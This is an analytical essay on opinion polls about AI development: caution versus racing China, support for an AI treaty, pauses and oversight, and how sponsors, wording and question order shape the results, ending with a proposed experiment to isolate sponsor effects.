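Several pollsters have asked people to choose between caution and competition. The table shows two questions from AIPI, which TIME reported, and one from Fox News, which Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The last question is from Public First, a British polling and policy consultancy, and its results appear in *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024).

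| Poll | Cautious option | Competitive option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, late June 2024, 1,040 US voters | A careful, controlled approach that prevents the release of tools terrorists and foreign adversaries could use | Moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose caution |
| The same poll | Using the American lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing | Building powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China | 50% to 23% for the cautious option |
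| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered US voters | A careful approach, to manage potential risks to the country | Rapid progress, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for caution |
| Public First, published July 2024, UK adults | Responsible development, even if this means slowing down and letting countries like China take the lead | Staying at the technological frontier, to have the world's most powerful systems | 43% to 39% for responsible development |

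The careful approach in AIPI's first question included keeping dangerous tools away from foreign adversaries, so a voter who worried mainly about China could choose it for that reason. The 75% result shows that few voters wanted an unrestricted race, but it doesn't show that voters would accept falling behind.

AIPI's second question is closer to the subject of a treaty, because one of its options would stop every country from building very powerful AI. Among those who took a side, 68% preferred that option. But under that option the United States would enforce the limit from a position of strength, whereas under a treaty other countries would agree to the limit and it would bind the United States too. Someone could therefore support the option and still oppose a treaty.

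The question also assumed that America was ahead, which many people may not believe. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI and 12% thought the United States was. Another 18% considered them about equal, and 33% were not sure. The results were more even when YouGov asked about each country's AI research separately in *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a poll of 1,068 citizens on 18–22 May. In that poll, 48% rated China's research as better than average, and the same share rated America's that way. Many people evidently have no firm idea which country is ahead, so they may also be unsure what the United States would lose from a limit on both countries.

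The Fox question produced the largest majority for caution, even though it named China. Fox drew its sample at random from a national voter file, so the result can't be due to who joins opt-in panels. But the question did not mention that America might lose its lead by being careful, so voters could hope for both caution and the lead. In Public First's question, respondents were told that responsible development might let China take the lead, and the cautious option was only 4 points ahead. With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error on that gap would be about 4 points, so the two sides may have been level.

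But one poll was British and the other American, and they were more than a year apart. In April 2026 Change Research, an American pollster, also asked 2,702 registered voters about the trade-off. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most preferred stricter rules for AI even if this might mean giving up the lead to China. More Republicans supported stricter rules than opposed them. In a March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters by the same firm, a majority wanted stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive globally. A majority in that survey also wanted to maintain America's lead in AI and slow China's progress.

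Americans were more divided in the Politico poll of September 2026. Goddard reports that respondents were "split" on whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. President Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead.

Change Research and Politico may have got different results because they asked about different proposals. Both mentioned the possible loss of the lead, so that can't explain the difference. Change Research's "stricter rules" could mean tests, labels or penalties, and people may doubt that these would really slow companies down. The slowdown in Politico's question would do so by definition. A treaty that capped the computing power used to train AI would be closer to a slowdown than to ordinary rules, so Politico's result is probably the better guide to how Americans would react if only their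 own country had to accept the cap.

A March 2026 poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, asked about each goal separately. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that more people supported AI guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The coalition has a stake in the result because its members include actors and writers whose jobs AI threatens, but AP-NORC found the same ranking.

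### What a reminder of China does

The most useful evidence that support for limits may not be firm comes from America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project linked to the former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich. The pollster McLaughlin & Associates and Gingrich's company, Gingrich360, surveyed 2,000 registered voters online for the project on 11–14 May 2024. The project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) contains the questions and results.

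The pollster first asked voters whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limit its development. Limits led by 66% to 19%. The pollster then told them that a slowdown at home might hand leadership in AI to China and its Communist Party, and asked whether that or rapid American development was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Of these voters, 43% chose Chinese leadership in AI, 36% chose rapid American development and 22% did not know. When the pollster repeated the first question, support for limits fell to 50% and support for rapid development rose to 33%.

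The lead for limits had shrunk from 47 points to 17. Support for fast development rose 14 points, with a margin of error of at most about 3 points, so the change is not due to chance. The project describes this as 14% of Americans changing their opinion, but 14 points is the net change, so if some people also switched away from fast development, more than 14% must have switched towards it.

Support for fast development rose in both parties, from 19% to 35% among Republicans and from 24% to 36% among Democrats. Exactly half of each party still preferred limits afterwards. The differences between generations were much larger.

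| Generation | Prefer limits, before → after | Prefer fast development, before → after | No trust in the Chinese Communist Party to keep an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby boomers and older | 73% → 52% | 14% → 30% | 89% |
| Generation X | 65% → 46% | 16% → 36% | 83% |
| Millennials | 60% → 50% | 25% → 33% | 65% |
| Generation Z | 55% → 53% | 34% → 35% | 30% |
| All voters | 66% → 50% | 19% → 33% | 74% |

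Some of the change probably occurred because people who hear the same question twice in a few minutes may guess that the pollster expects a different answer the second time. The survey had no control group that answered twice without hearing about China. But the youngest voters barely changed their answers, and they were also the least worried about China. Only 23% of them considered its leadership the greater risk, against 49% of the oldest group. We would expect this pattern if concern about China caused most of the change. The youngest group probably had no more than about 300 members, so its exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between 23% and 49% is far too large to be due to chance.

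These results may also explain why voters under 30 were the most likely to prefer a slower pace in the Fox poll, as Balara reports. Older voters were the keenest on limits before the reminder, but Fox mentioned China in the question itself, which seems to move older people towards favouring a faster pace. Opinion may also have changed over time, since AP-NORC's question about whether AI is developing too fast also found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 and over.

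The reminder covered the possible downsides of slowing down but not those of a race. That makes the survey a fairly tough test of support for limits, yet more respondents still chose them. America's New Majority Project seems right to conclude that the threat of a Chinese lead can "soften" support for restrictions, but that rapid development remains a minority position.

### Would Americans accept an agreement with China?

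In the same survey, 74% of voters had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with possible international agreements to limit AI development, while 14% had some trust and 4% had a great deal. Majorities of both parties were distrustful, with 66% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans.

People can distrust a government and still support a treaty with it. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles, and each let the other's inspectors visit its missile sites because neither trusted the other's word. The project's question did not mention inspections, and some of the 74% might accept an agreement that allowed them.

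In PPC's policymaking simulation, three months before the project's survey, 77% of registered voters favoured a treaty with an agency to inspect large-scale AI projects. If the simulation and the survey describe the same electorate, at least 51% of voters favoured the agency and also had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply. But PPC did not name China, and some voters might have answered differently if it had.

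YouGov's September 2026 question on pathogens, asked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is the closest to one about an American-Chinese agreement on AI. The 82% support for common safety rules shows that an agreement can be very popular even when the question names China. However, rules on pathogens would barely weaken either country's position in the competition over AI, and Americans would benefit from Chinese precautions even if they cared only about their own safety. Support for joint limits on frontier AI could be much lower.

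YouGov published 26 questions about China from its own May 2026 poll, and none concerned an agreement on AI. It did not publish another 101 questions, which may include one about such an agreement. 10% of respondents thought American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies, 53% thought they should not, and 36% were not sure. Sharing medical research had more support, with 39% in favour and 31% against.

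Americans are open to some kinds of cooperation with China. Among YouGov's respondents, 35% wanted a closer relationship with China and 15% wanted a more distant one. NPR's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026) describes a poll in which 62% opposed significantly reducing trade between the two countries, but seven in ten wanted to prohibit American companies from selling China sensitive high-tech products. People seem to distinguish between exchanges that benefit both sides and ones that would help a rival catch up. A treaty that required American companies to reveal how their models work would probably seem to help China catch up, while one that only let inspectors count chips in data centres might not.

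People may also picture different countries when a question mentions "other countries". Most of Gallup's respondents wanted to develop AI with allies, and even among Republicans only 19% preferred to work alone. Gallup's options covered allies and friendly countries, which for most Americans do not include China. In YouGov's poll, 54% considered China unfriendly or an enemy and 22% friendly or an ally. Some people who support international AI rules in other polls may likewise be thinking of rules among friendly countries, although a treaty on frontier AI would achieve little without China.

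British people also seem to support cooperation while wanting to compete. In Public First's poll, 68% wanted an intergovernmental organisation to monitor AI safety and security, and 39% put staying at the technological frontier first. Because these shares add up to 107%, at least 7% of respondents must have held both views, and the real share was probably much higher. The organisation would only have monitored AI, so people could support it without giving up on staying at the frontier.

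### What a treaty question leaves to the imagination

Most poll questions that mention China are about whether the respondent's own country should hold back, whereas a treaty would commit both countries to doing so. The United States and China can each hold back or not, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | China limits AI | China does not limit AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States limits AI** | A treaty that both keep | American restraint alone, or a treaty that China breaks |
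| **The United States does not limit AI** | Chinese restraint alone, or a treaty that America breaks | A race |

When Change Research and Politico asked about falling behind, they were having Americans compare the two outcomes in the right-hand column. People who would rather race than have America alone hold back might still prefer a treaty that both America and China keep, because it would remove the danger of falling behind. The close results in these polls therefore don't show that Americans would be closely divided on a treaty.

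Treaty questions that don't mention a rival have the opposite problem. The published wording of ControlAI's question in Britain and AIPI's in the United States mentions a treaty banning "smarter-than-human" AI, but not which countries would join or what would happen if one cheated. Most respondents probably imagined the outcome in the top left, since "an international treaty to ban" something suggests that the ban works. The polls may therefore measure approval of an agreement that everyone keeps. In a real debate, opponents would describe the outcome in the top right, as the project's survey did.

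A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 77% of voters would support a treaty they expected China to keep, as in PPC's survey, and 50% would support one they expected it to break, which is the share who still preferred limits after hearing about China. If the 74% who have no trust in the Chinese Communist Party expect it to cheat and all the others expect it to comply, total support would be

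$$0.26 \times 77\% + 0.74 \times 50\% \approx 57\%.$$

Support would be 20 points lower than in PPC's survey but still above half. The assumptions are crude, because supporters of a treaty may be more trusting than its opponents, and people might be quicker to reject a treaty that China was likely to break than to reject domestic limits. A less popular treaty, such as one banning superintelligence, could easily lose its majority.

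The Program for Public Consultation (2025) survey gives some evidence that a majority can support a treaty despite this objection. Respondents read an argument that enemies outside the weapons treaty could gain the upper hand, paired with a claim about civilian casualties, and 60% found it convincing. Since 74% favoured the treaty, at least 34% found the argument convincing and still wanted the treaty. However, the argument referred to enemies in general, and naming China might have made it more persuasive.

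The treaty's UN inspectors may also have reassured people who expected others to cheat. Distrust of China could make a treaty with strict inspections more popular than one without them, even though inspectors would also enter American facilities. Published polls have not compared the two, so it is unknown whether Americans would accept inspections at home in exchange for inspections in China.

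## Do the sponsor and the wording change the result?

Wording can change a result a lot. In June 2026, 63% of American voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21% of them preferred that ban to safety requirements. The effect of sponsors is much harder to establish. Campaign groups benefit from large majorities for limits on AI, but universities and news organisations have found similar majorities with similar questions.

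### Who pays for the polls

Three of the most active sponsors want governments to restrict advanced AI. ControlAI commissioned the British polls on a treaty and a global watchdog, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has polled American voters since 2023, and the Future of Life Institute commissioned Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey. AIPI says part of its work is educating policymakers and the public, so its polls are also campaign material.

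Political groups also commission polls. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, asked Americans about AI safety and oversight. America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, drew attention to the danger of falling behind China. Few other sponsors in this field favour fast development.

Governments can also have a stake in the answers. The British government asked about a government-backed AI safety institute in October 2023, when it was about to set one up. Universities and research centres usually have less to gain from a particular answer, although KPMG, which helped fund the University of Melbourne's survey, sells advice on AI. News organisations mainly want results that make a good story.

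The sponsor and the pollster are often different organisations. YouGov has polled for ControlAI, AIPI and CBS News, among others. A reputable pollster protects readers against invented answers and careless sampling, but the client has a large say in the questions. In June 2026 AIPI wrote the questionnaire and ran the survey itself, without an outside pollster. It recruited respondents through Cint, a supplier of opt-in panels.

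The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) reports that in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word, and that the results "tracked closely". This suggests that AIPI's large majorities don't come from an unusual panel. The check could not detect an effect of wording, because the wording was the same both times.

### How a sponsor can shape an honest result

A sponsor decides which subjects a poll asks about. ControlAI's page on its 2025 poll lists support for "interventions championed by ControlAI", such as licensing. A group that wanted faster development could have asked the same people about quicker access to medical AI, and might have found majority support for that too.

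Universities make such choices too. All nine proposals in PPC's 2024 simulation would have added regulation. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) questionnaire opens by mentioning, in order, AI's benefits, the concern that AI programs might cause harm or be misused, and the calls to regulate them. That is a fair introduction to a survey about regulation, but a survey about speeding up AI would have started differently.

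Small changes in wording can change the result even when the policy stays the same. In an American experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of respondents said the country should not *allow* public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a comparable group said it should *forbid* them. ControlAI and AIPI both used the word "ban" in their treaty questions. A softer verb might have won more support, so campaigners don't always seem to choose the wording that most helps their cause.

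Asking people whether they agree with a statement carries a different risk, which is that some will agree with whatever statement they are given. In the 1970s the American survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that about 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions. About 57% of a second, randomly chosen group agreed with the opposite statement. The two figures add up to 117%, so roughly 17% or more of people would have agreed with whichever statement they were given. An effect of that size could account for a fifth of the 82% agreement in AIPI's June poll that control should come before smarter-than-human AI, but it would not overturn the result. AIPI did not test the opposite statement.

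The answer options can also be unevenly matched. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked 750 Republican voters which of two quotations was closer to their view. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, had said "We've got to let the private sector cook", while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had promised to make sure "that things stay safe". Of these voters, 71% chose Bessent's quotation and 12% chose Sacks's. Safety is hard to oppose, and Sacks's slang gives no reason to agree with him.

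In the same survey, though, the same number of people (534 of the 750) wanted the law to require independent security testing, and that question set out three policies in plain terms. So the slanted pair of quotations doesn't seem to have created the majority on the other question.

Leaving out a policy's drawbacks usually changes the result more. Demand Progress published the results of two questions it put to the same 2,000 adults. When asked whether companies should have to prove that their AI systems are safe before release, 76% said yes. When they had to choose between more government oversight with slower progress and less oversight with faster progress, 54% chose more oversight and 23% chose faster progress. The two questions cover slightly different policies, but the second is closer to the choice a legislator faces.

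A sponsor can also choose the order of the questions. In the survey for America's New Majority Project, support for limits fell from 66% to 50% after a reminder of China. Both numbers are accurate for the question as people heard it, and a sponsor could put either in a headline.

After the interviews, the sponsor decides how to group and present the answers. The Future of Life Institute reports that only 5% of Americans support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", counting just those who wanted companies to develop advanced AI as quickly as possible. Bryson Gillette's slides show a larger group who were "bought in" to AI development, at 17% for expert-level AI. This group also includes people who would leave development to normal business processes. The summary of the same survey, however, puts the group at just under one in ten. Readers can disagree about which group supports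 the status quo, but the choice could more than triple the figure.

Finally, respondents may adapt their answers if they know who is asking. Ara Norenzayan and Norbert Schwarz showed this in a 1999 study in which people explained a mass murderer's motives. Participants wrote more about the killer's character when the questionnaire came from an "Institute for Personality Research" and more about his circumstances when it came from an "Institute for Social Research". PPC's respondents saw a privacy notice that mentioned the University of Maryland. Members of commercial panels often don't learn who the client is, so this effect is probably small in most polls on AI.

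### One sponsor, eight wordings

In its June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. The table gives the results.

| What respondents considered | Format | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Forced choice | 78% | 8% |
| A bill requiring companies to test models before release | Support or oppose | 71% | 13% |
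| More safety review or more focus on AI opportunity | Forced choice | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | Forced choice | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | Forced choice | 65% | 22% |
| A formal safety review before release | Support or oppose | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led or company-led safety standards | Forced choice | 62% | 24% |
| National-security tests by government experts | Support or oppose | 59% | 23% |

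The format explains little of the 19-point range. Support averaged 68% in the forced choices and 65% in the support-or-oppose questions.

The two questions at the ends of the range differ in several other ways. For the 59% result, AIPI told respondents that the federal government was working with AI companies to let government experts test the most advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons before release. Respondents then read that supporters thought this would catch serious risks early, and that critics thought it could give the government too much influence over private companies and slow down American AI.

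For the 78% result, respondents chose between two approaches. Under "no regulation", users would be solely responsible for illegal activity, and developers would face no additional rules. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including ones to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. AIPI says in its methodology section that its forced choices pair each option with its strongest objection, but this one did not, because it didn't mention what guardrails might cost or how much they might slow companies down.

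The lopsided alternative probably explains much of the difference. Few people want no rules at all, but opponents of government testing could prefer testing by companies or independent experts. The policies also differed, so someone who thought voluntary cooperation between the government and AI companies was too weak might have opposed the tests but supported mandatory standards.

The results by party fit this last explanation. Among Democrats, support was 26 points higher for mandatory standards than for government tests, compared with only 12 points higher among Republicans. The testing question described something the Trump administration was already doing with AI companies, and many Democrats may have disliked it for that reason alone.

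Question order may also have widened the range of results. In the published questionnaire, the government testing question is the first one about AI. The choice between guardrails and no regulation comes 15 questions later, after respondents have considered a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI. AIPI says it used "neutral ordering" but does not mention randomizing the order.

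The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) says the range comes from split-sample experiments, in which random parts of a sample receive different wordings. But its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) list 1,006 or 1,007 respondents for at least seven of the eight questions, so practically everyone must have answered all seven. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of wording from that of question order. It may also understate the effect of wording, since people who have just supported one kind of oversight have a reason to support the next.

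The AI Policy Institute wrote all eight questions, so they show only how much support varies between wordings that one campaigning organisation considered fair. A technology trade group might have asked about "a federal licence to release software" and found less than 59%. The institute states in its online summary that the size of the majority "depends on the question". The average across the eight wordings is 67%, so a sponsor that published only the highest result would report support 11 points above the average.

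In this poll, wording most clearly affected the answers about a ban, which is closer to the subject of an AI treaty. The ban would make it illegal to build AI more powerful than existing systems until research had shown it would be safe. AIPI offered this ban against two different alternatives and also asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with a related statement.

| What respondents could choose | For stopping until AI is safe | Against, or for the alternative |
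|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it | 82% | 8% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| The same ban, or mandatory guardrails | 21% | 66% |

At least 42% of voters must have chosen the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. These answers are consistent, because someone whose first choice was guardrails and whose last choice was no regulation would give both.

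This makes the 60% support for ControlAI's treaty harder to interpret. Respondents could support or oppose a treaty banning "smarter-than-human" AI, but the published results don't include the option of a treaty allowing such AI under strict safety standards. If British voters think like AIPI's respondents, many of the 60% would prefer the milder treaty. They would still support a ban, but a government would know that most of them would accept less.

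### Stop, pause or slow down?

Poll results seem to vary even more on the pace of AI development than on oversight. Support for stopping or pausing development ranges from 30% to 64% in the surveys below. The 2023 figures come from Vox and the Politico figures from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

| Poll | What respondents could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for AIPI, 2023, 1,001 US voters | Slow down or speed up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
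| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, 29 September–5 October 2025, 2,000 US adults | Each approach separately | 64% for an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, 73% for slow, heavily regulated development |
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 US adults | Pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Quinnipiac University, published 30 September 2026, US adults | Four options | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |

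In the Future of Life Institute's poll, Bryson Gillette had respondents rate a pause and slow development separately, each on a scale from strong support to strong opposition. Since 64% supported the pause and 73% supported slow development, at least 37% supported both. People can be content with either approach, even though companies can't pause development and continue it slowly at the same time.

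People who supported both approaches had to pick one in Quinnipiac's question. If 34% of all respondents supported both and picked the slowdown, support for a pause would fall from 64% to Quinnipiac's 30%. The overlap of at least 37% is therefore large enough to explain the whole difference between the polls. The real explanation is probably more complicated, because the surveys were a year apart and their conditions differed. "Proven to be safe" is a stricter test than "until their safety can be evaluated", and some people who favour a short stop would reject one that might never end.

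Politico's and Quinnipiac's September 2026 polls were only about two weeks apart, and neither sponsor campaigns for a pause. Politico let respondents choose between pausing and continuing, and 48% wanted a pause. Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, and 30% wanted to stop. Many people who choose a pause over continuing seem to prefer a slowdown. A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September also found that very few wanted to stop AI completely.

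Quinnipiac's two cautious options add up to 77% for stopping or slowing down, the closest match to AIPI's 72% for slowing down. The university found slightly more caution than the campaign group. This doesn't prove that AIPI's question was neutral, because AI progressed for three years between the polls, and one covered voters while the other covered adults. But it makes it unlikely that AIPI's interests were the main reason for the 72%.

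America's New Majority Project, a conservative sponsor whose interests oppose those of the previous one, found a similarly large majority for caution. On its first question in May 2024, asked before any mention of China, voters favored limits on AI by 66% to 19%. The project's outlook appeared mainly in what it asked next.

Three pollsters, using different panels in different months, asked nearly the same question about the pace of AI, and the share who said it was too fast varied by only one point. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% gave that answer in February, while 19% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too slow. In a July YouGov poll, 63% said "too quickly", 24% "about right" and 2% "too slowly". The Los Angeles Times reports 64%, 27% and 8% for similar answers in AP-NORC's autumn survey.

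### The pause question, asked again

In spring 2023, two organisations polled Americans within a few weeks of each other on an open letter's proposal for a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults whether they supported or opposed "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". YouGov first told them that over a thousand technology leaders had signed the letter, and quoted its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity".

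Of these respondents, 69% supported the pause, 13% opposed it and 18% were not sure. The question did not mention anyone who opposed a pause, which could have pushed people towards support.

YouGov then tested this by splitting a new sample into three groups. One group saw no introduction, one read about the letter's supporters, and one read about supporters and opponents. The introduction hardly changed the result. Rethink Priorities reports that support was between 58% and 61% in all three groups, and opposition between 19% and 23%. In the group that read about both sides, 60% were in support and 21% were opposed.

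Support was still at least 8 points lower in every version of the second poll than in the first, although the same company ran both and one of the three versions repeated the original framing. Something other than the introduction must have changed, perhaps the mix of people who answered or the mood in the first days after the letter. Results from two different pollsters could easily differ by this much for reasons unrelated to their sponsors.

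Rethink Priorities, a non-profit research organisation, repeated the exercise later in April with 2,444 adults. It worded the question more neutrally, mentioning that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and briefly giving the view of others who disagreed. It estimated 51% support and 25% opposition, with 20% neutral and 4% who did not know.

Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral framing may explain the lower support. This is possible, but YouGov's two-sided version had 60% support, 9 points more than the Rethink Priorities survey. Rethink Priorities also reported a neutral group, so undecided people did not have to take a side, while YouGov's published results show no such group. Among people who took a side, support was 67% in the Rethink Priorities survey and 74% in YouGov's two-sided version, so the neutral group explains only part of the gap. The rest could come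 from the wording or from the sample, which Rethink Priorities recruited on the online platform Prolific and adjusted with a statistical model.

In January 2023 Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% were in favour and 41% against. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question in the same survey as its pause question, and estimated 70% for and 21% against. It therefore found less support for a pause than YouGov did, but more support for regulation than Monmouth did. If Rethink Priorities' own outlook had shaped both results, they would probably have differed from the other pollsters' results in the same direction.

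In a third comparison, only 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, whereas Rethink Priorities estimated 48%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine hostile machines. Rethink Priorities also offered more answers between the extremes, and it could not determine which difference mattered most. The phrase "smarter-than-human" in treaty questions could have a similar effect to Monmouth's description, but it accurately describes the AI that the treaty would ban.

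### An agency: 78% and 77%

The two most similar results from different sponsors concern an international agency. ControlAI, a campaign group, reported 78% support in Britain for a global watchdog. PPC, which is based at a university, found 77% support in the United States for an agency to inspect large-scale AI projects. The two findings appear to confirm each other.

The agreement between the polls is some reassurance that ControlAI's wording didn't greatly inflate support. If it had added 20 points, ControlAI's figure would probably be well above the one from the Program for Public Consultation (PPC), which had experts from both sides review its material. But the polls differed in country, year, wording and briefing, and the effects of these differences could cancel out. For example, British people may be keener on international rules, while PPC's long briefing on the risks of AI may have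 raised Americans' support to a similar level.

The British and American results also no longer match when one compares supporters with opponents. Supporters outnumbered opponents by roughly ten to one in Britain but by only a little over three to one in America, where PPC's format left few people undecided.

Two American polls from 2026 are a closer match in place and time. In June, the campaign group AIPI asked about shared international safety standards. A month earlier, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters about coordinating AI regulation with other countries. Among people who took a side, support was 68% in the AIPI poll and 51% in the Fox News poll.

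Most of that gap probably comes from the attractive-sounding alternative that Fox offered, national independence. AIPI's question also made a serious case against shared standards, including a warning about China. The interview methods also differed. About three-quarters of Fox's respondents spoke to a live interviewer, while all of AIPI's answered online. People may find it awkward to tell an interviewer that they have no opinion.

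### How to isolate a sponsor effect

An experiment could settle what these comparisons can't. Researchers would first write down the terms of one AI treaty, including who joins, what it limits and how inspectors check compliance. Three organisations, such as a group that campaigns for a ban, an AI industry association and a university team, would then each write a poll question about it, choosing their own introduction and answer options as sponsors do in practice.

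A single pollster would draw one sample and give each respondent one of the three questions at random. The three groups would otherwise be alike, apart from sampling error, so a difference in support between them would show how much the choice of question mattered. All three organisations would have to agree beforehand to publish every result.

The sample would need to be fairly large. With $p$ for expected support and $d$ for the smallest difference worth detecting, the usual formula for an 80% chance of finding a real difference gives

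$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \times 7.84}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}500$$

people in each group. About 4,500 respondents would therefore be enough to detect a 5-point difference between any two authors at 60% support, or somewhat more after allowing for weighting and for making three comparisons.

If the questions produced different results, a second stage could show why. Researchers would swap one element at a time, such as combining the industry association's introduction with the campaign group's answer options. A separate test would measure the effect of the sponsor's name alone. Everyone would get the same question, but some would read that a campaign group had paid for it, others that an AI company had, and the rest would see no sponsor.

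No pollster appears to have published such an experiment on an AI treaty. YouGov's test of the pause question comes closest because it assigned wordings at random, but it asked about only a six-month pause, and its three versions did not come from rival sponsors. The experiment would not be especially expensive for this field, since it would need 4,500 interviews, fewer than half of the 10,163 that the British government commissioned for its nine-country survey in 2023.
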